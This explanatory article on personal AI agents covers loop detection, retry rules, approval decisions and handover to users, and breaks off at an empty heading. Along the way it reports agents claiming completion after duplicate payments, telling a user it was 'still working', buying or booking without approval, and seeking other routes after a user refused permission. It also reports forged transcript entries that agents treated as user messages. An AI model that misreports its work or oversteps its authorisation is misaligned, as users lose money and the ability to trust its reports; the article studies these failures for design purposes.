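An agent looking for a cheap flight opens a fare, finds that it excludes luggage, goes back to the list, opens another and then returns to the first. Each action changes the page, so a check for clicks that have no effect doesn't detect the stall. The model can also give a sensible reason for every step.

In *BrowserForge*, 22 of the 100 runs fell into this group because the agent went back at least three times, and another 20 ended in five or more scrolls in a row. These labels are crude, since someone who compares three hotels also goes back three times.

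On longer tasks, an agent can do a lot of useful work and still not finish. The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, often kept working without converging on a result. In one presentation task, it searched and edited by hand but ended with approximate picture objects instead of the required animation. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so more steps did not necessarily help. All the models analysed spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them.

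### Ending silently

If the model writes "I'll now enter the delivery address" but leaves out the action, the program may treat the sentence as a final message and stop, leaving a half-filled checkout page in the browser. *ClawBench* records a run on the grocery site Instacart in which the agent entered an email address to log in and stopped before reaching the checkout. The median failed run of one weaker model took 20 actions and 454 seconds, and its log listed `agent_idle` as the reason for stopping.

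An agent may tell the user it is still working when it is not. A columnist in Mint described a friend who asked a chat assistant to transcribe a meeting and was told for hours that it was "still working on it". After a day, the friend gave the job to another assistant, which finished in five minutes. The column does not establish what the first assistant was doing.

A model cannot detect this kind of stall by itself, because it runs only when the program calls it. Something outside the loop has to detect that the calls have stopped.

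### Setting time and step budgets

The simplest safeguard is a limit that the program enforces regardless of what the model writes. Before the task starts, the program sets a maximum number of steps, total time and spending. It also sets a shorter limit on the time since the last action, to catch runs that end silently. The program updates the counts after every step, and when one reaches its limit, it stops the run and saves the record.

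LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, stops after 25 steps by default, according to *The cognitive companion* (2026). That limit would cut off most genuine attempts at the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, where Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps when it took one action at a time. In *BrowserForge*, 8 of the 100 runs hit a limit of 30 steps while still making plausible progress. Even a low limit stops loops late, since an agent that starts clicking a dead button at step 4 wastes 21 steps before a limit of 25 stops it.

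*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) ran two small models on the original OSWorld, a set of much shorter desktop tasks, with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. With higher limits, fewer runs ran out of steps, but a larger share of the failures were false claims of completion.

A limit also has to cover the part of the program that repeats. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches agent code for "infinite agentic loops", paths that can call a model or tool again and again without an effective limit. The tool scanned 6,549 code repositories and flagged 74 places, of which the researchers confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In one project, the code kept calling the model as long as the model requested another web search, and each search made the record longer. The code had an exit command, but it ended only an inner loop, so the outer loop continued.

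Those 47 projects are 0.7% of the repositories, but that share does not measure how often agents stall. The tool examines code without running it, and Hou and colleagues exclude agents that make no progress for reasons the code does not reveal. For example, an agent whose code sets a sound limit can still use every step clicking the same button that does not work.

### Comparing page states

A program can catch repetition earlier by comparing each step with recent ones:

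1. After each action, it records the action and a short fingerprint of the resulting page, leaving out clocks, adverts and other parts that change by themselves.
2. It compares the new pair with the last few pairs.
3. If the same action has led to the same page three times, it raises an alarm.
4. It also looks for short cycles, such as opening a page, going back and opening it again.

The first check in Lee and Choi's detector uses only the agent's actions. It raises an alarm when three of the last five actions are of the same type and near the same point on the screen. Typed text has to match exactly, because entering three different names in three boxes is not a loop. The detector also finds repeating cycles of two to four actions.

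False alarms occur when a task requires repetition, such as clicking "+" three times to book for four passengers. When Lee and Choi lowered the threshold from three repeats to two, the success rate of the model they tested fell from 34.8% to 33.0%, barely above the 32.8% it achieved without any intervention. They suspect the detector interrupted legitimate repeats. The method also misses longer or irregular cycles, and a fingerprint that includes a rotating advert will make otherwise identical pages look different.

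A looser comparison can ignore small changes, but those may be the ones that matter, as when "Payment pending" becomes "Payment complete". *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) applies the idea to drafts of an answer, stopping the loop after two revisions in a row that barely change the meaning. In its worked example, the loop stopped at round four instead of six. The measure cannot distinguish a finished answer from a stuck agent, because both can produce small changes.

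### Tracking completed subgoals

An agent's progress is easier to judge against a list of intermediate results. For the parking permit, the list could contain an open session in the right account, a saved vehicle number, an accepted payment and a new expiry date on the account page. After each step, the program checks which results have been achieved and counts the steps since the last new result. If the count passes a limit, the agent has probably stalled, even if every page it visited was different.

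The items on the agent's list need to be facts that the program can check, because an agent that ticks off its own list can record progress it has not made. The program should also recheck earlier items, since the session may expire and undo the login. *OSWorld 2.0* has such lists, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task, but its annotators wrote them by hand and used them to score the final result. A personal agent has to produce a list for a task that nobody has prepared.

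This method gives false alarms on tasks that require long searches, where an agent may read 30 pages before it finds the one fact it needs. It also misses stalls when the list contains easy items that do not lead to the goal, because the counter returns to zero each time the agent completes one.

### Using a separate monitor

A monitor is a second program, sometimes with its own model, that reads the agent's record while the agent works. A monitor with its own timer can also detect when the record stops growing. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) gives a formal test that a monitor could apply. The test checks whether a group of steps repeats the meaning of the group just before it, with no observable progress. If a model judges this, the monitor can recognise a loop even when the agent words each attempt differently.

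A judge may mistake a careful search for a loop, or miss a real loop because it accepts the agent's explanation that this attempt is different. Lee and Choi ask the agent's own model to confirm each alarm from the rule-based detector, but withhold the detector's evidence so that it does not bias the answer. The agent's stated reasoning is also an unreliable guide. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) placed models in runs that already contained several useless repeats, and some changed course without mentioning the repetition.

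How much a monitor helps depends on the agent. In *VLAA-GUI* (2026), an agent system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.67% on OSWorld with a module that interrupts loops and 71.63% without it. Removing the component that checks for completion lowered the score by nearly three percentage points. On those short tasks, stopping too early was a bigger problem than looping for a strong model.

### Breaking the loop

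An alarm is useful only if the agent then does something else, and telling it to do so often fails. When Lee and Choi added a written warning to the input of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, another small open model, it repeated the exact action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of recovery attempts failed. Chen and colleagues tried refusing repeated calls and returning the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block.

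When the agent is stuck in a loop, CANDID prompts the model for four possible next actions, deletes those that match the loop and has the model choose from the rest. In one case, the agent kept pressing "paste" with an empty clipboard, though its suggestions also included typing the web address. This method and a stricter check on claims of completion together raised the model's success rate from 35.3% to 38.8%. The gain is modest partly because trying a different action does not help if the task is beyond the model's ability.

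### Retrying a payment or a message

Repeating a search only wastes time, but repeating a payment can charge the user twice. Suppose an agent submits a £40 deposit payment and the page hangs. The agent sees the same frozen page whether the request never arrived, is still on its way, or went through but the confirmation was lost.

An agent that receives no confirmation of a payment can check the account and try again only if the payment is missing. This works when the payment has already gone through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated billing, mail and other services in 25,930 runs. The models were told to perform each action exactly once. When only the confirmation was lost, the leading models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs and weaker models in 18%.

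If the agent checks while the first request is still in transit, it finds no payment and sends a second request, and then the original arrives. The same leading models created duplicates in 56% of these runs. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. If the first request is lost, the agent must eventually send another to finish the task. The agent can't tell a slow request from a lost one until it arrives, so it will resend slow requests too.

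An idempotency key removes the ambiguity. The sender attaches this unique label to a request, and the service carries out at most one request with each label. If the agent resends the deposit with the same key, the service returns the result of the first payment and takes no more money. When Li made every simulated service accept keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the runs that still had duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the second.

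A connector can send such a key if the service accepts one. An agent that clicks a shop's "Pay" button usually can't add one, because the shop's own page writes the request. A cautious program therefore handles an uncertain payment or message as follows:

1. Before acting, save the details that would identify the result, such as the recipient, the amount and the key if there is one.
2. After a timeout, turn off automatic retries. In Li's tests, a layer of software that resent requests without telling the model cut the share of runs with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%.
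3. If the request had a key, resend it with the same key.
4. Otherwise, check the order history or sent folder, and allow for delays. The search in Li's simulated sent folder lagged by two minutes, so an early search could miss a message that had already gone out.
5. If the result is still missing and the service gives no maximum delay, stop and report the outcome as uncertain.

The last step matters because the agent may not tell users about a duplicate. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

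### A rule for when to stop trying

Even when an action is safe to repeat, an agent must decide how many attempts are worthwhile. The following rule is an illustration, and none of these products is known to use it.

Let *p* be the unknown chance that one attempt works, and suppose that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). After *n* failures, high values of *p* are less plausible, because the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging *p* over the updated distribution gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt works. If success is worth *V* and an attempt takes resources worth *c*, the agent should stop when *V*/(*n* + 2) is less than *c*. It does not need to consider later attempts, because each failure lowers the chance that the next one works.

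Suppose that success would save the user 10 minutes and each attempt costs 1.5 minutes:

| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt works | Expected saving in minutes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5.0 | Try |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3.3 | Try |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2.5 | Try |
| 3 | 1/5 | 2.0 | Try |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1.7 | Try |
| 5 | 1/7 | 1.4 | Stop |

The agent stops after five failures, having spent 7.5 minutes.

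The rule assumes that a failure wastes only time, but a few more attempts with a wrong password may lock the account. It also assumes that attempts are alike, yet when a server is busy, an attempt in ten minutes may have a much better chance than one now. The agent also has to count every attempt of the same kind. If it can restart the count by describing the same click as a new approach, the count will never reach five.

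The rule is most misleading when repeating the same action can never work, as with a button that stays inactive until someone ticks a box. The uniform prior treats that case as practically impossible. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of facing such an obstacle, and the uniform prior applies otherwise. After *n* failures, the chance that the next attempt works is then 1/(*n* + 2)². After one failure it is 1/9, which makes another attempt worth 1.1 minutes. The attempt takes 1.5 minutes, so the agent should stop after the first failure. If the error message shows that the obstacle is permanent, even one repeat wastes time.

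## When to stop and ask the user

A stalled agent has to stop. In many other cases the agent can continue, but the user may not want it to take the next step.

Suppose a user texts "sort out dinner for Friday", and the agent finds a restaurant with a free table. The agent can book the table, ask first, or fill in the booking form and leave the user to submit it. It can prepare other actions in the same way, such as by saving an email as a draft or filling a shopping basket without ordering.

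If the agent prepares an action before asking for approval, the user has something specific to judge, such as a table at eight with a stated cancellation fee. The work is wasted if the user says no, and the table may go to someone else before the user answers. The agent also has to be sure that the preparation itself doesn't do anything the user hasn't approved. For example, colleagues can see a draft in a shared document as soon as the agent writes it.

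### Weighing the risk against the interruption

Let *q* be the chance that an action is not what the user wants, *L* the loss from such a mistake, and *a* the loss from interrupting the user. Acting without asking has an expected loss of *q* × *L*. If the user's answer always prevents the mistake, asking has a loss of only *a*, so the agent should ask when *q* × *L* is greater than *a*.

Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, had Instinct handle her dinner reservations during a trip to New York. According to the Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, the agent booked a table for an evening when it knew she had other plans. The restaurant's no-show fee was $50 a head. Suppose the table was for two, so *L* is $100. Benning says the agent works perfectly 90% of the time, which suggests 10% as a rough value for *q*. The expected loss is $10. If she values the time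 and attention needed to read and answer a text at $1, the agent should ask.

The restaurant agreed not to charge her, so the only harm was the trouble of cancelling. The agent could not have counted on that when it made the booking.

Now suppose the agent writes a reply to a friend's invitation and saves it as a draft. There may be a 30% chance that Benning doesn't want it, but deleting it takes a few seconds, worth perhaps 10 cents. The expected loss is 3 cents, so a $1 question is not worthwhile. Even if she were certain to reject the draft, the loss would be only 10 cents. Sending the draft is a separate decision with a much larger *L*.

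The rule also determines how sure the agent needs to be. The agent can act without asking only if *q* is at most *a*/*L*, which is 1% for the reservation. If the loss were $10 instead of $100, the limit would be 10%. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) applies the same idea to a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that the agent may take without asking. The more severe an action's consequences, the more confident the agent must be that the action falls inside the envelope.

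Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general version for tasks with many possible actions and questions:

1. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It calculates the average benefit of each action and notes the best one.
3. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers, finds the best action after each, and averages the benefits according to how likely the answers are.
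4. The improvement over acting now is the value of the question. The agent asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds the user's cost, and otherwise acts.

A question has no value if its answer would not change what the agent does, however unsure the agent is. If the answer would show for certain whether the planned action is wrong, and would prevent the whole loss if it is, the question's value is *q* × *L*, where *q* is the probability that the action is wrong and *L* is the loss it would cause.

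Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative, asking until the model's stated confidence passed a fixed threshold, works badly when stakes vary. In one test, a correct guess of an animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10, so any single threshold led to too many questions about animals or too few about diseases. The researchers set the penalty for each question themselves, whereas the maker of a personal agent would have to estimate it for each user.

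### Estimating the chance of being wrong

*q* can remain high for several reasons. The request may have two readings, as when the user has two accounts with the same service. It may omit preferences, as "book a flight to London" omits the budget and departure time. The agent may also have overlooked a fact, such as Benning's other plans.

Agents sometimes do more than the user asked. Heute, an Austrian newspaper, reports that one Instinct user had to pay $200 because the agent reserved a table at a Tokyo restaurant when he had asked only for options. Another lost $300 because the agent cancelled his flight too soon. Heute's article draws on the German technology site t3n, which cites The Atlantic. These third-hand accounts don't include the exact wording of the users' requests, so it is unclear whether the agent overrode a clear request or misread a vague one.

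The easiest way to get a value for *q* is to ask the model for its confidence, but the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its output. If it has misread "find me some options" as "book one", its stated confidence in the booking will be based on the same misreading. Dong and colleagues' method also has this weakness, because its first step prompts the model for the probabilities.

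*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well models decide when to ask. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models judged every scenario five times. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios for comparison, and their agreement was only moderate.

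Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting, but the user asked for the move in one version and only for a list of calendar conflicts in the other. Every model was at least 78 percentage points less likely to act when the user had not requested the action. Models can therefore recognise the kind of overreach in the Tokyo story when someone shows them the proposed action and asks about it.

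The models asked the user much less often when they had to carry out the task themselves. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask in 47.5% of its judgments on these scenarios, but it ended only 4.2% of the task runs by asking. All ten models asked less when acting. In the task version, the model had to come up with the action itself and no text mentioned permission, so the experiment does not identify the cause of the drop. Even so, a developer that only asks a model whether it would check with the user may greatly overestimate how often the model does so.

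The wording of the question also affected how often models chose to act. Across five equivalent ways of presenting the same decisions, one model's rate varied by only 4.2 percentage points, but another's varied by 52.5. An estimate of *q* that shifts this much with the wording is a poor basis for spending someone's money.

A program could estimate *q* from the user's past decisions instead. If the user has rejected 2 of the last 20 proposed bookings, 10% is a reasonable starting point. This only works if the user read the other 18 before approving them.

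### Which actions users want to approve

The size of *L* depends heavily on whether the user can undo the action. A file in the Trash is easy to restore, but an email can't be recalled once someone has read it. The user also has to notice the mistake in time. A wrong calendar entry is easy to delete, but it can make someone miss an appointment if nobody catches it first.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how people react when an agent doesn't ask. Twenty computer-science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. They used it for five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5:

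| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 participants complained that OpenClaw had sent the email without checking with them, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told it to send the email once it was written but still thought "there should exist a guardrail", because the participant might have wanted to change the text. For an email like this, *q* has to include the chance that the user would object to the wording, even if the user is certain to want an email sent.

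Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without permission. A milder form occurred in the scheduling task, where eight participants were surprised that the agent had saved a file they had not asked for.

There is only limited evidence that delegation regret is separate from disappointment with the result. The email task had both the lowest success rating and the strongest wish for approval, so some participants may have wanted a preview because they disliked the email. The researchers also don't claim that irreversibility alone caused the difference between tasks. They had classed the submission check as high-stakes and irreversible, but the agent only identified the file and left the submission to the student. Unlike the other tasks, the email also reached another person.

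The participants also never had to answer approval prompts during the session. They said they wanted them, but it is unclear how they would feel after answering fifty.

Whether other people will see an action seems to have little effect on whether models take it. In DelegationBench, making an action irreversible lowered the models' rates of acting by 17 to 63 percentage points, but making the result visible to others had almost no effect on most of them. Each comparison used only 12 pairs, built from three situations, and some of the reversibility pairs also changed something else. If the pattern holds, a model that decides for itself when to ask may fail to ask about the emails and posts that worried these students most.

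### What a question costs

Questions take time and can keep the user involved in a task they wanted to hand over. In Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún. The agent took 21 minutes to find one for $767, then stopped once for the traveller's details and again for permission to buy. Both stops were reasonable, but they meant the reporter could not leave the agent to work alone. An ordinary search in Google's AI Mode took less than 10 seconds to find a flight $138 cheaper.

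How much a question disrupts the user depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks. An agent can sometimes find the answer itself, which leaves the user free for questions that only they can answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies the choice between asking the user and finding the answer independently when several tasks share one person's attention. Asking immediately makes more sense when the agent has other work to do while it waits.

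Agents can often ask fewer questions without doing much worse. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks and measured the burden their questions put on the user's attention, with an extra penalty for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions lowered this burden by 36% to 73%, and they kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with no limit. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%. An average like this could hide an expensive mistake, so an agent that has used up its questions should prepare a payment and leave it for the user to approve.

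Frequent prompts also make each approval less reliable. People may approve familiar requests without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through prompts they recognised and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Repeated approvals may therefore reflect fatigue instead of trust, and a program that estimates *q* from them would set it too low.

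Some users of coding agents turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Some users turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to problems.

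The basic rule assumed that asking always prevents the mistake, but the user may approve an unwanted action anyway. If the chance of that is *r*, asking reduces the expected loss by (1 − *r*) × *q* × *L*, and it is worthwhile when this amount is greater than *a*. For Benning's reservation, *q* × *L* was $10. If she approves 95% of unwanted bookings without noticing, the question saves her only 50 cents on average and costs $1.

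If the agent follows the formula literally, it will now book without asking, although the booking is as risky as before. A better response is to lower *r* by making the question clearer and dropping less useful questions. Each needless prompt takes a few seconds and also makes the user less likely to read the next one.

An agent can also reduce prompts by having the user approve a whole plan at the start. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that do this. But a plan contains only what the agent expects. A user could approve "Sell the keyboard to the highest bidder" as a sensible plan without being told that a stranger will receive their address.

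### Fixed lists and their gaps

Many makers use an approval list instead of calculating *q* and *L* for every step. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which the program first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and asks the user to approve everything else. Makers sort actions into these groups by how easily the user can undo them and how much damage they could do.

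A list is predictable, and ordinary code can enforce it whatever the model writes. It fails when its categories don't cover an important action. Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked Instinct to show her alternatives from the same shop. The agent picked a bikini and sent her a link to approve the choice. She says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming the purchase and could not cancel the order.

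According to Benning, Instinct sends an approval link for anything involving a credit card, but this order used store credit. If she is right, the rule should have covered any purchase, regardless of payment method. The program could have blocked the final order button until she approved. This rule is harder to build because the program has to recognise the final step on every shop's website, including those where the button just says "Continue".

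Matt Robb was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, where his profile contained his pickup address, according to Boston 25 News. The "always allow" permission he had given Muse therefore covered both harmless replies about the keyboard and the disclosure of his address, which he could not take back.

A prompt that asked only "Send a message to the buyer?" might not have helped Robb. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A seller has to give a buyer the address at some point, and the danger here came from sharing it before Robb knew anyone was coming. Muse could have answered questions about the keyboard without checking with him, then asked him once before it accepted an offer or gave out the address.

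A user's refusal can also be unclear about what it covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to finish the task after a user denies a permission. This helps if the user objected only to the method. But if a user refuses access to a shop's website because they don't want the purchase, the agent should not try the shop's app instead. The program therefore needs to record what the refusal covers.

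Judging each case separately can catch actions that no written rule anticipated, but it relies on the model's weak estimates. Models do much better with written rules. When Pochampally gave three models explicit policies, they chose correctly between acting and asking 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. This is a reason to write down the important rules.

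A crude list of risky words can also score well without reflecting good judgement. To show this, Pochampally wrote a rule, after seeing the scenarios, that asked for permission whenever certain risky words appeared. It agreed with the human labels more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

The two methods can work together if the list sets a minimum. The program always asks before actions such as spending money or credit, contacting someone new, disclosing an address or deleting something permanently. The model can ask additional questions when a request is unclear, but it can't cancel a question the list requires. For small purchases, the user could set a weekly total and let the agent spend up to it. The program would have to track the total, since twenty $5 orders that each seem harmless add up to $100.

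This arrangement would probably have stopped the bikini order and the Tokyo booking. It might not have stopped the agent from cancelling the flight unless the list also included giving up something the user had already paid for.

### The rules that developers publish

Google, Anthropic and Meta describe when their agents ask for confirmation. For OpenAI, the table is based on observations from *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, before OpenAI introduced dots. The Google rules come from Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, which covers an experimental agent separate from Spark. The Muse rules come from Meta and from Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

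| Product | When it asks | What the user can set |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Agent | Before sending messages, changing the user's data, buying, submitting web forms or scheduling events | Confirm or decline the planned tasks one by one or all together |
| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | Before each action in manual mode; when an automatic review finds it necessary in auto mode; never in skip mode | Choose one of the three modes |
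| Meta, Muse | Before sensitive actions, such as sending email or buying | Limit a permission to a task, service, transaction or period |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT chat mode | Before every action that has a permission attached | Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent mode | Michael and Roesner found no way to approve or deny actions in the remote browser | They found no permission settings for that browser |

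Google's list includes the most outcomes. The company's "Confirm all" button lets users approve items quickly but makes it easy to accept one without reading it. Google also advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline when the task runs may be unable to stop a mistake.

Anthropic leaves more of the choice to the user. Manual mode gives the user the most control but also the most prompts, so it has the greatest risk of approval fatigue. Auto mode prompts the user less often because an automatic reviewer checks actions instead, but the reviewer can wrongly allow an action or block a harmless one.

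Meta separates its Muse agent from the program that enforces the agent's permissions. A second agent, called Sentinel, has to approve anything that Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user when needed. Meta's executives told Axios that asking about every small action can lead people to approve requests reflexively, so Muse carries on with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Robb's sale shows that this approach depends heavily on which tasks count as lower-risk and how broad the user's authorisation is.

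In two of these products, as in the store-credit case, a limit on one route leaves another open. Google warns that Gemini Agent may still use Gmail through its browser after the user disconnects the Gmail app. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode, in its remote browser, freely took actions, such as opening Gmail, that required permission elsewhere in ChatGPT.

They also found that a setting may not do what its name suggests. The Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude once created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the program had marked the action as not requiring approval. Under the basic rule, asking about a draft would have wasted the user's time, but this user had chosen to be asked, and the only stricter setting blocked the action entirely.

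## Handing control to the user and taking it back

When a website asks for a password or shows a CAPTCHA that the agent can't pass, the user may have to take over briefly. In a takeover, the user controls the agent's browser or computer directly while the agent waits. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes this from an interruption, in which the user stops the agent but doesn't act on the page. One of its examples of takeover is Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent.

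Suppose Daniel asks his agent to book the 10:15 ferry on Saturday for two adults and a car, for up to £100. The agent finds a place for £84 and fills in the names. When it clicks "Continue", the ferry company's website asks for Daniel's password and a code that it will text to his phone. The agent has neither, so it needs Daniel to enter them.

### Pausing and saving the state

To hand control to the user, the program first stops requesting new actions from the model. If the browser is still carrying out the previous action, the program has to abort it or let it finish. Letting it finish is usually better for a short step, such as typing a name. A click on "Pay" may be impossible to abort because the request has already left the browser. The program should record the last action and whether its result is known.

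It then saves what the agent will need later: Daniel's request and price limit, the steps so far, the account, the page address and the details typed into the form. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that saves its agents' internal state at intervals so that a user can resume a session. The system in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) copies the whole virtual machine, including open tabs, typed text and downloaded files, so that a second agent can continue from a half-completed form. The system's instructions rule out reusing a state in which the browser has crashed or the first agent went to the wrong website.

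Copying the browser does not pause the time limits on the ferry company's server. The company may hold Daniel's place for 20 minutes and end the session after 30. A restored page would still show the 10:15 sailing at £84 even when neither the place nor the price is available.

The saved record can also be wrong because someone has altered it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line coding agents. In all eight runs, each agent resumed a session, loaded a forged entry from the saved transcript and treated it as a message from the user. A personal agent that resumed from such a file could follow an instruction that its user never gave.

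### Reaching a user who is away

Daniel is in a meeting and doesn't see the agent's message until 40 minutes later. A program that waits indefinitely for his reply will leave the task stalled, while one that gives up too soon will discard the agent's work.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers developers cloud browsers with a handover feature (*Human in the Loop*). The developer's script sends the user a link to the live browser with instructions, then waits until the user presses "Done" or "Failed". The wait has no time limit by default, but the script can set one of up to 30 minutes. Cloudflare suggests two or three minutes for ticking a box and 10 to 15 for a long form.

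The link lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most. In Cloudflare's sample code, the link lasts five minutes but the script waits for ten. If Daniel opened the message after seven minutes, his link would have expired while the script was still waiting, so the program needs a way to send a new one.

Cloudflare's service also sends the script the same completion event whether the user finishes or time runs out, with a field that shows which happened. If time ran out and the script ignored that field, it would continue as though Daniel had logged in.

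A task can also stall if the user leaves after taking control. Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* covers an agent that operates a whole desktop. If the user leaves the task view without releasing control, the task stays in takeover mode. The agent waits for the user, who may think it has resumed work.

*Richard* (2026), a phone assistant that people control by voice, avoids this confusion by keeping separate records of whether the user is connected, how far the task has got, and whether the user has received the result. If Daniel's phone loses its signal, only the connection record changes. The program doesn't cancel the booking or treat an undelivered message as read.

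Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. A red dot marked tasks that needed the user. Five participants found the dot clear, and two found its design confusing, including one of the five. Four found it easy to pick up a task again, and two found it hard. One of those two said it was hard to go back if they had "missed the point". Two people asked for a summary of where each task stood. All 12 already knew something about agents, so newcomers might need such a summary more.

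### Taking over the browser

When Daniel opens the live view, he needs to work out what the agent has done and what it wants from him. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) studied a similar moment, recording 41 people in a simulator during the first seconds after they took back control from an automated car. It focused on those seconds because a driver's mental state changes quickly then and the risk is higher. Daniel has an advantage over a driver because his agent can stop and let him read before he touches anything.

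Showing Daniel all of the agent's reasoning may not help him. Many agents show their text on one side of the screen and the live browser on the other. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. A short instruction beside the page, such as "Log in, then press Done. I have not paid yet", would tell Daniel most of what he needs to know.

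Users also step in when the agent has not asked. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with an agent. Participants intervened when the agent clicked the wrong thing, went in circles, ignored a preference, or could not get past a menu or CAPTCHA. Some stopped it before it acted because they feared a mistake they could not undo. On the ten tasks that everyone did, people carried out an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps, or about 18%. The paper's overall totals imply a larger human share, 1,476 of 4,224 actions, or about 35%, so both figures are uncertain.

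When a user takes control without being asked, the user and the agent can end up acting at the same time. Suppose Daniel decides to take a later ferry and takes over the browser while the model is choosing its next click. He selects the 12:30 sailing, and two seconds later the model replies with an instruction to click "Continue with 10:15". If the program carries out that instruction, it overrides his choice.

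*Task-State Governance* (2026) prevents this with a counter, which it calls an epoch:

1. The program labels each request to the model with the current number, say 7.
2. When Daniel pauses the agent and changes something, the program raises the number to 8.
3. The model's reply arrives with the label 7.
4. The program sees that the numbers differ and discards the reply.

The counter works only on actions that the program hasn't yet sent. If the click on "Continue with 10:15" has already reached the website, Daniel needs to know that before he does anything else.

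A related safeguard is to refuse any change based on an outdated view. *Ring-0 by Default* tested this with files that another party edited while a coding agent was working. Claude Code's own editing tool rejected a change if the file had been modified since the agent last read it. The editing tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the other party's edit, and all three products did so when they changed the file through a shell command. However, in all 99 valid runs with real models, the edit survived because the agent reread the file or only added to it.

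Websites rarely give an agent such a check, and pausing the agent doesn't lock the account. While Daniel is logging in on his phone, his partner could book the same ferry from a laptop. The agent would see that booking only if it looked at the account again.

### Why logins need special care

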